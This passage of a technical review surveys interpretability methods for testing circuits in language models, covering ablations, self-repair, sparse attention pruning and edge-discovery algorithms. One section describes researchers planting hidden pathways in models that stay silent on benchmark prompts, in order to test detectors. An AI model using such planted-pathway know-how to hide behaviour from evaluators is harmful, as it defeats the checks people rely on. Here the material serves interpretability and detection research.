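When the random circuits were enlarged to include every edge in the model, replacing them did less damage on IOI and greater-than than replacing only the circuit being tested. This happened under interchange ablation but not under zero ablation, probably because interchanging every edge amounts to running the partner prompt, whereas interchanging only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts. Some of the damage in a complement test may therefore come from this mixing. Shi and colleagues conclude that this damage alone is not enough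 to judge a circuit.

### Checking against a method with natural inputs

Another approach is to estimate the same dependence without changing the activations and check whether the two estimates agree. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this for long chains of written reasoning in *Thought Anchors*. They took 20 solutions to mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences each, from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. For each sentence, they blocked all attention to it from later tokens, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed.

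The researchers stopped the model just before a sentence and let it write the rest 100 times. They could then check how often a given later sentence, or one like it, appeared when the model wrote something different in place of the original sentence. Because the model produces all of this text itself, its inputs remain ordinary.

The two measures were weakly correlated. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 solutions, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. One reason for the weak agreement is that resampling also picks up indirect effects, where one sentence leads to a second and the second to a third, while blocking attention is meant to isolate the direct effect. Resampling is also noisy. The agreement makes it unlikely that the effects of blocking attention are pure disturbance, but with a correlation of 0.20, disturbance could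 still account for a good deal of them. Bogdan and colleagues list as a limitation that blocking attention forces the model to process out-of-distribution information.

### Looking for unusual activations

Measuring how far each altered state lies from natural ones gives another, imperfect guide to which results to distrust. Grant and colleagues showed that some unusual states are harmless, while others give the expected answer through a mechanism that natural inputs never trigger. Testing whether a detector can find the harmful cases requires a model in which the correct classification is known.

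Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such models by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. A hidden unit computes

max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to an MLP and u is a chosen direction. The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is silent on all of them and the model's behaviour doesn't change. An intervention that pushes x further along u can make the unit fire and alter the answer. Liu and Chen ran each intervention with the pathways switched on and off. If it produced the intended answer only when they were on, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

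Liu and Chen used two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" and choosing a singular or plural verb. They scored each detector by the probability that it gives a random wrong-mechanism success a higher suspicion score than a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. Distance from the nearest natural state scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and no more than 0.62 on the verb task. Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change.

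Their own detector restricts every MLP neuron after the intervention to the range it covers in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. When the hidden pathway drove individual neurons out of their normal range, the detector scored 0.82 to 1.00. In a harder version, where every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Moving the activations towards similar natural ones before applying the limits raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but it remained at chance level (0.48) for the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

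In unmodified models, the detector flagged at most 0.8 percent of the cases in which standard interventions succeeded. This is reassuring only about problems in which neurons leave their range. At the same threshold, the detector caught 80 to 94 percent of planted cases of that kind, but at most 2.6 percent of those in which neurons stayed within range. The interventions also changed the residual stream at only one token position, so the low rate doesn't directly apply to cutting many edges.

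Interventions optimised for success need particular care. Liu and Chen trained a method to search for a direction in the activations that controls the answer. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100 percent of its successes went through the planted pathways, but the share was much smaller with the harder, in-range kind. Optimal ablation also trains its replacement values, so it could in principle find such shortcuts. It has less freedom to do so, because a constant can't carry the answer from one prompt to another.

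### Retraining after the cut

If the problem is that a model was never trained with edges missing, one can train it that way. Hooker and colleagues introduced this control for image classifiers in 2019 as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They deleted the pixels that an explanation method had ranked as most important from both the training and test images, then trained a new classifier on the altered images. Because the new classifier had learned from images with missing pixels, unfamiliarity could no longer explain much of any drop in accuracy.

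The same retraining procedure works for edges. If a model still fails after ample training without them, the remaining edges probably can't carry the information it needs, although the training may simply have failed to find a solution. A recovery is harder to interpret, because the original model may never have needed the removed edges, or the retrained model may have learned another route. Retraining therefore reduces the distribution shift, but it also changes the model being studied.

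### When a cut changes nothing

Self-repair occurs when later components make up for part of an ablation. For example, the backup heads in GPT-2 small kept IOI performance almost intact without the Name Mover Heads. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described the same behavior in whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B and called it the hydra effect. When self-repair occurs, the fall in performance understates how much the missing part contributed.

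This sounds as if a backup waits for a failure and then switches on, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of the compensation is already there in the intact model. In their true-or-false task, they changed the dose λ on the neurons that carry the verdict and measured how much each later unit supported the correct answer. This contribution followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

A unit with own = 1 and γ = −2 contributes −1 at the normal dose of +1, so it works against the correct answer. When the upstream signal is neutral, at λ = 0, it contributes +1. The unit follows the same rule throughout and is only opposing the signal less, but an experimenter who saw only these two states might think that a backup had switched on.

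Of 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A line fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes. This evidence is narrower than the general claim because Ahmad and colleagues selected the units in the true-or-false task for output weights that favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsehood, and because the line holds only for doses between −1 and +1.

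Even in a model with no repair, a component can matter without being individually necessary. Khemais (2026) proves this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* for an idealised model that gives one answer when the sum of its components' contributions is positive and the other when it is negative. Suppose component i contributes c_i(A) on prompt A and c_i(B) on prompt B. Patching the component from A into B changes the total by c_i(A) − c_i(B), and deleting it on B changes the total by −c_i(B), so neither change limits the size of the other.

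Suppose that three components each contribute 1 on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B, that everything else adds 0.5 on both, and that the sign of the total determines the answer. The totals are 3.5 and −1. Patching any one component from A into B raises B's total to 0.5 and flips the answer, so each component is sufficient to change it. Deleting any one from B raises the total only to −0.5, which leaves the answer the same, so no single component is necessary under ablation. The answer flips only when all three are deleted. Real transformers are not simple sums, because later layers respond to what earlier ones write, and Khemais derives a correction for the interaction between a head and the MLP in the same layer. But the example shows that an edge can contribute to the answer even if removing that edge alone doesn't change it.

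Removing components in combination can reveal such hidden contributors. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes scoring a component by how much its removal changes the output after the main circuit is gone, minus how much its removal changes the output of the intact model. If removing a component changes the output by 0.1 in the intact model and by 0.8 without the circuit, it scores 0.7, while an irrelevant component scores about zero.

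Khan and colleagues tested a version of Laya that they had fine-tuned with randomised names. Its answers followed misplaced names on only 11.2 percent of questions, so the name edges appeared to have little influence. Blocking the description edges in layers 14 to 17 raised the rate to 55.9 percent. The model was still using the names, but the descriptions normally had more influence on its answers.

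The animacy experiments tested for backups by removing the whole circuit and repeating the search on the remaining edges. The best replacement had a faithfulness below 0.0005 in every model. A second search, after removing only the top 20 edges, reached at most 0.056. This adds little evidence, because removing those edges had already reduced the faithfulness of the entire remaining model to about the same value. Both searches also used the original ranking method and prompts, so they could have missed a backup spread thinly over many edges.

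## Cutting token-to-token edges in a trained model

The simplest way to find out how many attention edges a frozen model needs is to delete those with the smallest weights and repeat the model's usual tests. Most people who do this want faster models, because the number of edges grows with the square of the text's length. Few set out to explain how the model works. Their experiments measure how much performance survives, but usually don't identify which of the remaining edges that performance depends on.

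### Keeping only the largest weights

Ji, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *On the Distribution, Sparsity, and Inference-time Quantization of Attention Values in Transformers*, set all attention weights below a threshold to zero after the softmax, without retraining. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two older models in which every token can read from both earlier and later ones, on guessing hidden words in Wikipedia text, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and judging the sentiment of a sentence. With about 80 percent of the weights removed, performance fell by only 0.1 to 1.3 percent. BERT kept 99.9 percent of its performance at guessing hidden words with 87 percent removed, while RoBERTa lost more on sentiment than on the other tasks. A threshold of 0.001 removed about 80 percent of the weights, so each deleted edge was very weak, but they can still matter together because 300 of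 them may hold almost 30 percent of a query's attention.

Top-k selection fixes the number of edges instead. Each query keeps the k keys with the highest scores, and the softmax runs over those alone, so their weights grow, as under score masking. Synk, Hoover and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* on Meta's open Llama language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged accuracy over eight benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, using prompts that were typically about 1,000 tokens long. In their main comparison of three Llama models, accuracy levelled off by k = 15, and the newest model needed only 10 keys to match full attention, about 1 percent of those available at the end of such a prompt.

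Harder questions over longer texts gave a similar result. *Kascade* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B did as well with the top 2.5 percent of keys as with all of them on questions that require combining facts from several documents. On a related dataset, the 256 tokens with the most attention received 95 percent of the total in almost every layer and head.

Exact top-k selection must compute every score before discarding any, so engineers call it an oracle and try to approximate it with less computation. *Kascade* treats the oracle's accuracy as an upper bound, but *How Much Dense Attention is Necessary?* (2026) points out that a set of edges chosen for the task could in principle do better than the set with the most attention. A model that fails with its top 10 edges might therefore still succeed with a different 10.

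### What top-k selection leaves in place

A small k doesn't make the whole computation sparse. Synk and colleagues apply top-k selection when the model generates new tokens, and in their largest tests the model had already processed the prompt with full attention. With a prompt of 100,000 tokens and an answer of 100, each head has about 5 billion edges within the prompt and 10 million from the answer back to the prompt. Removing 98 percent of the answer's edges therefore removes only 0.2 percent of the total. The prompt's tokens have already exchanged information through the edges within the prompt, so one remaining edge may lead to a vector that summarises much of the surrounding text.

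The discarded keys also influence the result, because the head has to compare the query with every key to find the best 10, and a change in any one key could alter the selection. Fixing the edges in advance would be a stricter test of whether the model can perform well without the other edges.

The surviving edges also don't all lead to the same small set of tokens. In *Token Sparse Attention*, Jo, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared the top 1 percent of tokens in different layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Neighbouring layers shared a moderate number, but the overlap fell quickly as layers got further apart, and heads within a layer also ranked the tokens differently. When they let each head work on a reduced set of tokens in every layer, performance fell substantially, so they restricted the method to the half of the layers that changed the tokens' vectors least. The method is more restrictive than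 top-k selection because a token dropped from a head also can't read from other tokens in that head.

### Searching for the smallest mask

Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Stream*, use sparse attention to explain a model instead of speeding it up. At 100,000 tokens, the attention weights of a single head take up about 20 gigabytes, so storing them all is impractical. Stream looks for a small set of edges without ever computing the full pattern. It works separately on each head:

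1. Stream groups the tokens into blocks, typically of 32, which is roughly a sentence.
2. For each block of queries, it divides the text into k branches of equal size.
3. It splits every branch in half and scores each half by the largest dot product between a query in the query block and a key in the half's first permitted block.
4. It keeps the k best halves and splits them again, until each is a single block.
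5. It runs the model with only the selected edges. A binary search over k then finds the smallest value at which the model still reproduces two consecutive tokens of its original output.

Suppose a text has 1,024 blocks and k is 4. The four branches start with 256 blocks each and shrink to one block in eight rounds. Each round scores eight halves, so the search computes 64 scores instead of 1,024. This is faster, but because a single block represents each half, the search may discard a half whose important block lies further along.

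Rosser and colleagues tested Stream on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model doing mathematical reasoning, with texts of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. Stream removed 97 to 99 percent of the interactions between tokens. They also tested it on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, doing needle retrieval, in which the model must repeat a fact planted in a long stretch of irrelevant text. Stream removed 90 to 96 percent of the interactions in that test, at lengths of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

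These percentages must cover only the pruned layers. Rosser and colleagues leave the first three layers intact because pruning them does too much damage, and those layers alone contain 11 percent of the edges in the 28-layer DeepSeek model. The intact layers also let every token attend to all earlier ones before the first pruned layer.

The headline range of 4 to 10 percent doesn't fit every successful retrieval either. In one example with 1,000 tokens, Gemma found the needle with k = 6 but missed it with k = 3. At k = 6, each query block keeps up to six of 32 key blocks, which leaves about a third of the block pairs that a next-token model allows.

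The criterion for success is lenient, because a reasoning text may run to thousands of tokens and reproducing two of them doesn't show that the same edges could support the rest. Rosser and colleagues did find that a model that passed this test typically went on to produce the whole original output. But the search chooses k separately for each text by checking against the known output, so a mask that works for one text may not work for another. Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims about the remaining edges.

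Retrieval also failed for needles near the end of texts longer than 8,000 tokens, probably because k is the same for every query block. With k = 4, the eighth block keeps four of its eight candidates, while the 32nd keeps four of 32.

It is unclear how much pruning caused these failures. Rosser and colleagues report them for s ≥ 0.1, where s sets the strength of pruning, and their text associates a larger s with more pruning. Their formula implies the opposite:

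k = ⌊1 + (T/b − 1)s⌋

Here T is the number of tokens and b is the block size. For 10,000 tokens in blocks of 32, s = 0.1 keeps 32 key blocks per query block and s = 0.9 keeps 281. The failures make more sense if the text is right and the formula is wrong, but the value 0.1 can't be converted into a density.

### Weight and contribution

All of these methods choose edges by attention weight or by the scores behind it, and so ignore what an edge carries. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how much each edge adds to the output in the direction that the output finally takes. For query i and token j, the contribution is

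c_ij = a_ij × (‖v_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, v_j)

where a_ij is the attention weight, v_j is the token's value after the head's last matrix, o_i is the output, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. The cosine is 1 if the value points in the same direction as the output, 0 if it is at right angles and −1 if it points the opposite way. The contributions sum to one, but some can be negative.

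For example, suppose a head gives weight 0.6 to a sink with value (−1, 0), 0.3 to a name with value (10, 0) and 0.1 to a third token with value (0, 4). The output is (2.4, 0.4). The name contributes 1.22, the third token 0.03 and the sink −0.24. The sink has twice the name's attention weight, yet it slightly reduces the output.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared four ways of ranking tokens in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set the values of the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked tokens to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They left sinks out of the removals because deleting them does disproportionate damage. If a ranking is good, removing the highest-ranked tokens should harm prediction and removing the lowest-ranked ones should not. Raw attention weight did worst on both tests and contribution did best, at every removal rate. Accounting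 for direction brought the largest improvement.

In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight alone explained only 5.5 percent of the variation in contributions. Without the first token, it explained 44.9 percent, and weight multiplied by the cosine explained 83.4 percent. These figures concern an attention layer's output, not the model's predictions.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also conclude that sinks actively cancel the effect of many small, unimportant weights, and so do more than absorb spare attention. The first token's values tended to point slightly away from those of other tokens (average cosine about −0.2), and the model's predictions got steadily worse as the researchers shrank these values towards zero. Shrinking the values is a form of zero ablation, so unfamiliar activations may account for part of the damage.

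If attention weight poorly predicts how much an edge contributes, top-k results probably overstate how many edges a task needs, because some of the k edges kept contribute little. Top-k selection also tends to keep the attention sink because its weight is large, which may help explain why the method harms performance so little.

### Cutting a few chosen edges

Researchers can also cut only a few chosen edges. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) did this with their attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study how a model recalls facts. A typical prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". "Beats Music" is the subject, and the other words express the relation.

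The experiment used about 1,200 prompts that each model had completed correctly. In some runs, it stopped every attention head at the last position, where the model predicts the answer, from reading the prompt's subject. In other runs, it blocked the other words instead. Information can easily bypass a single blocked layer, so the experiment blocked a window of neighbouring layers at a time and moved it through the model. The window covered 9 of the 48 layers in the largest GPT-2 and 5 of the 28 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

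Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the original answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking its attention to the other words had the largest effect in earlier layers, where the probability fell by 35 to 45 percent. The last position therefore seems to collect the relation first and then the fact about the subject. Most of the information from the subject came from its last token. In GPT-2, blocking all the other subject tokens usually left the prediction intact, but blocking the last one typically reduced its probability by 50 to 100 percent.

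Some of this damage had little to do with the fact itself, because blocking attention to the first position often lowered the probability substantially, whatever word was there. When Geva and colleagues left the first position open, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40 percent instead of 60. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation shrank from about 20 percent to less than 5. But the peaks stayed in roughly the same places, so the order in which information arrives is better established than the size of each effect.

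This is evidence that certain edges matter, but it doesn't show whether the others do. In a six-token prompt with a three-token subject, the knockout removes 27 of GPT-2's 1,008 edges per head position across its 48 layers, or 2.7 percent. The 97.3 percent left in place include the edges that carry information from the rest of the name to the last subject token.

If knocking out an edge has no effect, that doesn't prove the model doesn't use it. Blocking attention to the relation in one layer of GPT-2 made no significant difference, but blocking it in nine layers did. Information can pass through a neighbouring layer, or it may have reached another token before the blocked layers begin. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this leakage and blocked several consecutive layers at once to reduce it.

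The important edges also change with the prompt. An edge that seems dispensable when the model can copy an answer from the prompt may be essential when it has to recall one. In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) placed a short generated text containing the answer before each factual question. With this text present, blocking the last position from reading the subject lowered the answer's probability by less than 5 percent in Llama-2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2 2.7B. Blocking it from reading the answer in the added text lowered the probability by 20 percent in Llama-2 and 25 percent in Phi-2.

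Models may also differ in how the subject's last token acquires its information. Geva and colleagues traced most of it to early MLPs, but *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention layers contribute more in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. That study blocked the output of whole layers, so it doesn't identify which edges are involved.

### Tasks that need many edges

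A few edges should be enough for finding one fact, but they may not be enough for a head that has to combine information from many tokens. If the head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, each gets a weight of 0.001, and any 10 hold 1 percent of the total. Zeroing the other 990 weights shrinks the output to about a hundredth of its size. Renormalising the remaining weights restores the size, but the output is then an average over 10 tokens instead of 1,000.

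Suppose the head measures the share of tokens that are "x", and the true share is 30 percent. An estimate from 10 random tokens would typically be wrong by about 14 percentage points, since √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10) ≈ 0.14. Top-k selection could do worse, because small score differences determine which tokens stay and may favour one kind of token over another.

Synk and colleagues measured this difference with RULER, a benchmark of 13 synthetic tasks on long texts. They estimated what share of keys an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needs in order to keep 95 percent of its full-attention performance.

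| Task | Share of keys needed |
|---|---|
| Find one needle | 0.001% |
| Follow a chain of variable assignments | 0.11% |
| Answer a question | 0.23% |
| Find several needles, or one among many similar ones | 0.27% |
| Find the most common words | 8.87% |

Finding common words requires almost 9,000 times as large a share of the keys as finding one needle. Tasks on which the model spread its attention more evenly generally needed more keys, with a correlation of 0.85. The average over RULER hides much of this variation because eight of its 13 tasks involve needles. The averages are also erratic for the longest texts. At 131,072 tokens, the model scored 73.6 with 128 keys, 58.5 with 8,192 and 75.2 with all of them, so no single score at that length reliably shows how many keys are needed.

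An imperfect search for the best keys could explain some failures, but exact top-k selection fails at word counting too. *Certified Sparse Attention via Perturbed Retrieval* (2026) compared it with a method that reads the same number of keys but perturbs the selection afresh at every step. Both came close to full attention on ten other long-text tasks. These are the scores for finding common words in texts of about 32,000 tokens:

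| Model | Full attention | Exact top-k | Perturbed selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 27.8 | 12.0 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3 | 86.0 | 44.4 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 74.8 | 34.4 | 74.4 |

Top-k selection evidently kept enough edges, and the problem was which ones it kept. A changing sample can represent the many small weights that top-k selection always discards. The model can work with few edges at each step, but this complicates the idea of a small computation path, because if different selections work about equally well, the edges in any one of them have no special role.

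Sparsity can improve an output when most tokens are irrelevant. *Beyond Sparse Weights* (2026) proves this for a simplified setting in which one planted token stands out from the others. Top-k selection gets closer to the right output than full attention when the task mainly needs the planted token, because the other tokens then act as noise. Full attention gets closer when the task needs the overall average. The study also tried to predict which method would do better on real retrieval and counting tasks by estimating the balance between these two needs, but found that a single number doesn't describe the tasks adequately.

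*The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader comparison. It covers six methods that need no retraining, nine tasks, texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, and models from three families with 4 to 72 billion parameters. It distinguishes tasks by scope, which is how much information the model has to process, and by dispersion, which is how hard that information is to find.

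Keeping only 5 percent of the query-key pairs caused minimal losses on questions about a single passage, under every method. Performance fell substantially at 10 to 20 percent when the model had to answer several questions or retrieve several facts at once. On tasks with high scope or dispersion, such as listing the chapters of a story in which nobody buys anything, some methods reduced performance even when they kept 33 to 50 percent of the pairs.

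The task of following variable assignments belongs to the last group, although Synk and colleagues needed only 0.11 percent of the keys for it. Much of this gap comes from differences in method. Synk and colleagues chose individual keys exactly for each new token, whereas several methods in the larger comparison prune the model's reading of the prompt and select whole blocks or columns of edges. Some of those methods' failures are therefore due to crude selection, so the failures don't establish how many edges the task requires.

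Lower densities did less harm on longer texts. At 5 percent density, the average loss relative to full attention was about 33 percent for 16,000 tokens, 26 percent for 32,000 and 20 percent for 64,000. Nawrot and colleagues estimate that keeping the loss near 20 percent requires a density of one in 10 at 16,000 tokens, one in 15 at 32,000 and one in 20 at 64,000. A query at the end of the text would therefore still need more keys as the text grows, roughly 1,600, 2,100 and 3,200 at these lengths. *HySparse* (2026) warns that small errors can accumulate when a model trained with full attention generates a long text with sparse attention, which is one argument for training models with sparse attention.

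Aggregation sometimes holds up better than retrieval. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on texts of up to a million tokens, mostly with attention limited to one-sixteenth of the text. Scores for finding common words stayed close to those with full attention up to 512,000 tokens and fell by a few points at a million. The largest losses, from 256,000 tokens onwards, came when the model had to find one needle among many similar ones. At 512,000 tokens, the model can still attend to 32,000 keys, which may be plenty for estimating which words are common, but it can't find a particular needle if the block containing it isn't selected.

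## Cutting edges between heads and MLP layers

Unlike attention edges, component edges have no weights that researchers can sort them by. To find a small circuit of component edges in a frozen model, researchers have to cut edges and measure the effect, or estimate it. They can't try every combination, because GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges have about 2^32,000 subsets. Of the three best-known algorithms, ACDC tests edges one at a time, edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, and Edge Pruning trains an adjustable switch for every edge.

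### Testing one edge at a time

ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole model and removes edges greedily. It takes a set of prompts, a matched prompt for each, and a threshold τ.

1. ACDC begins at the logits and works back towards the token input.
2. At each component, it takes the incoming edges in turn and cuts each one by interchange ablation.
3. It measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's. If the cut adds less than τ to this distance, the edge stays cut. Otherwise the edge goes back in.
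4. The edges that remain at the end are the circuit.

The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the full model's probability for each possible next token and q is the circuit's. It is 0 when the two agree. If the model is certain of "Mary" and the circuit gives "Mary" and "John" 50 percent each, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.

ACDC kept 68 edges for the greater-than task, and all of them belong to the circuit that researchers had found by hand. That circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction. This overlap doesn't show how well the 68 edges perform, but in a later run by Khadka, ACDC found a greater-than circuit of 84 edges with a faithfulness of 0.94.

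The 68-edge result also depends on a fortunate setting. That run used the task's own measure, the probability difference, instead of KL divergence. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC's edges with the hand-found circuit over a range of thresholds and scored the agreement by the area under a curve, where 1 is perfect. On greater-than, the score was 0.85 with KL divergence and only 0.46 with the probability difference. Task measures also allow a circuit to overshoot the full model. On IOI, some circuits reached a logit difference above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model.

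ACDC also drops one of two inputs when either alone is enough. Suppose a later unit computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y), and x and y are both 1. The output is 1. Setting x to 0 leaves it at 1, so ACDC cuts x. Setting y to 0 now changes the output, so ACDC keeps y. The order of testing decides which input stays in the circuit. ACDC also tends to miss heads that lower the right answer's score. On IOI, a strict threshold gave a circuit with nine heads, all of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified, but it included none of these negative heads. A looser threshold recovered some of them, along with several heads outside the published circuit, and the total rose to 443 edges.

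### Estimating the effects from gradients

ACDC has to run the model at least once for every edge it tests. Neel Nanda's edge attribution patching (EAP), from 2023, replaces these runs with an estimate. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

(z′_u − z_u)ᵀ ∇_v L

Here z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the original and matched prompts, and L is a loss, such as the negative logit difference. The gradient ∇_v L measures how fast the loss changes with each number in v's input. Scoring every edge in the model needs only one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes the gradients.

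The estimate treats the loss as a straight line, so it fails where the loss is flat near the original prompt but not further away. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this with a version called EAP-IG, for "integrated gradients". They blend the token vectors of the two prompts in m steps and average the gradient over the blends:

(z′_u − z_u)ᵀ (1/m) Σ_k ∇_v L(s′ + (k/m)(s − s′))

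where s and s′ are the token vectors of the original and matched prompts, and k runs from 1 to m. They use m = 5.

Suppose an edge carries z = 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the matched one, and the loss is max(0, 2 − z). Cutting the edge raises the loss from 0 to 2, but the EAP score is 0 because the loss is flat at z = 4. If the blends move z in equal steps, EAP-IG takes the gradient at 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The gradient is −1 at the first two points and 0 at the rest, for an average of −0.4. The score is therefore (0 − 4) × (−0.4) = 1.6, much closer to the true effect of 2. Averaging also allows KL divergence as the loss, which plain EAP can't use because the divergence and its gradient are both zero when nothing has been cut.

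Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with real patching of every edge in GPT-2 small on six tasks. They looked for circuits with 1 to 2 percent of the edges that kept at least 85 percent of the model's performance. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six tasks. The gap was widest in subject-verb agreement, where "The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by "are", and in naming categories, where "diamonds, and other" should be followed by "gems". With 2,000 edges, EAP-IG reached full faithfulness on the category task, while EAP reached about half that. But on IOI, both methods stalled at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while real patching soon passed 0.8.

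### Overlap with a known circuit

Hanna and colleagues show that a circuit can share many components with one that researchers found by hand and still be unfaithful, since a few missing edges can stop information from getting through. EAP's circuits have this kind of overlap, which earlier studies took as a sign of success. In the agreement task, however, EAP gave a low score to the essential edge from the token input to the first MLP. Many of the heads it chose had no surviving inputs, so the clean-up step that deletes such heads left the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits empty.

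They also tested circuits on each other's tasks. Circuits with more components in common generally did better (a correlation of 0.86), but moderate overlap did not reliably predict performance. The circuits for naming categories and for matching capitals to countries had an overlap of 0.58, meaning that 58 percent of the components in either circuit were in both. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on categories, so a single overlap score could not predict both results.

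Conmy and colleagues' results for docstring completion in a four-layer model are an even clearer case. ACDC found a 34-edge circuit that closely resembles the 37-edge circuit reconstructed from earlier manual work. The full model scores the right argument name above the wrong ones by an average logit difference of 0.48. The averages for the two circuits are −1.7 and −1.6, so both score a wrong name higher on average. A larger ACDC circuit with 98 edges brought the difference back up to 0.32.

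### Learning which edges to keep

ACDC decides on one edge at a time, and EAP scores each edge as if all the others were in place. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, adjust all the edges together. They turn the on-off choice for each edge into a mask z between 0 and 1, so that an edge can carry a blend of its contents on the original and matched prompts, za + (1 − z)ã. Their aim is to

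minimise E[D(p_model ‖ p_circuit)] subject to 1 − |C|/|G| ≥ c

where D is the KL divergence, |C| and |G| are the numbers of edges in the circuit and the full model, and c is the share of edges to remove. The procedure, Edge Pruning, has four steps:

1. Freeze the model's weights and give each edge a mask.
2. Run the model with the blended edges and measure the KL divergence from its normal predictions.
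3. Adjust the masks by gradient descent to lower this divergence plus a penalty, λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)², where s is the current share of removed edges and t is the target share. The target rises during training, and so do λ₁ and λ₂ while the circuit falls short of it.
4. Round every mask to 0 or 1.

Bhaskar and colleagues also give each component a mask that can switch off its whole output, because it was hard to remove enough edges by training edge masks alone. The method needs a lot of memory. Each component reads a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the model has to store each earlier output separately instead of adding them all into one residual stream.

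On GPT-2 small, they compared the three methods on prompts that the searches had not seen. These are the results for IOI with about 30 sentence templates, when each method kept 3.4 percent of the edges:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 search prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 search prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
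| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning was clearly the most faithful. It also matched ACDC's faithfulness and task performance on IOI with 2.65 times fewer edges (1.2 percent of the total instead of 3.2). ACDC was easy to match, though, because its circuit of almost the same size had a divergence of 0.92, worse than guessing between the two names. Edge Pruning's lead was also large on greater-than, but on single-template IOI and on choosing "he" or "she", it was clearly ahead only at the smallest sizes. In two compiled transformers, it recovered the correct circuits exactly.

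Training masks may select a subnetwork that produces the right output in a way the model doesn't normally use. Conmy and colleagues tested an older method, which learns masks over components instead of edges, on a network whose weights they had scrambled. To some extent, it could still find subnetworks that imitated the original model, even though the scrambled network had no working algorithm. They didn't test Edge Pruning, which came later.

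### Two circuits in a 13-billion-parameter model

Bhaskar and colleagues then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, using 32 high-end GPUs. The model had to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They searched for one circuit with prompts that gave instructions and another with prompts that gave three worked examples. Each circuit left out more than 99.96 percent of the edges.

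| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instructions | Accuracy, examples | Same answer as model, instructions | Same answer as model, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Found with instructions | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

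The claim that these circuits match the full model refers to accuracy, which fell by 2.75 and 2 percentage points on the kind of prompt used in each search. But the instruction circuit gave a different answer from the model on 10 percent of prompts. If every answer is either True or False, answers changed from right to wrong on about 6.4 percent of prompts and from wrong to right on 3.6 percent, and these changes partly cancel in the accuracy figure. Guessing would also get about half the answers right if True and False are equally common, so the circuits only need to account for the model's accuracy above that level.

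Two random sets of edges of these sizes would share less than one edge on average, so the 653 shared edges are good evidence that the two circuits are related. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. They examined only a small part of the circuits in detail, and note that even a very sparse circuit in a model this large is hard to interpret.

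### What the percentages count

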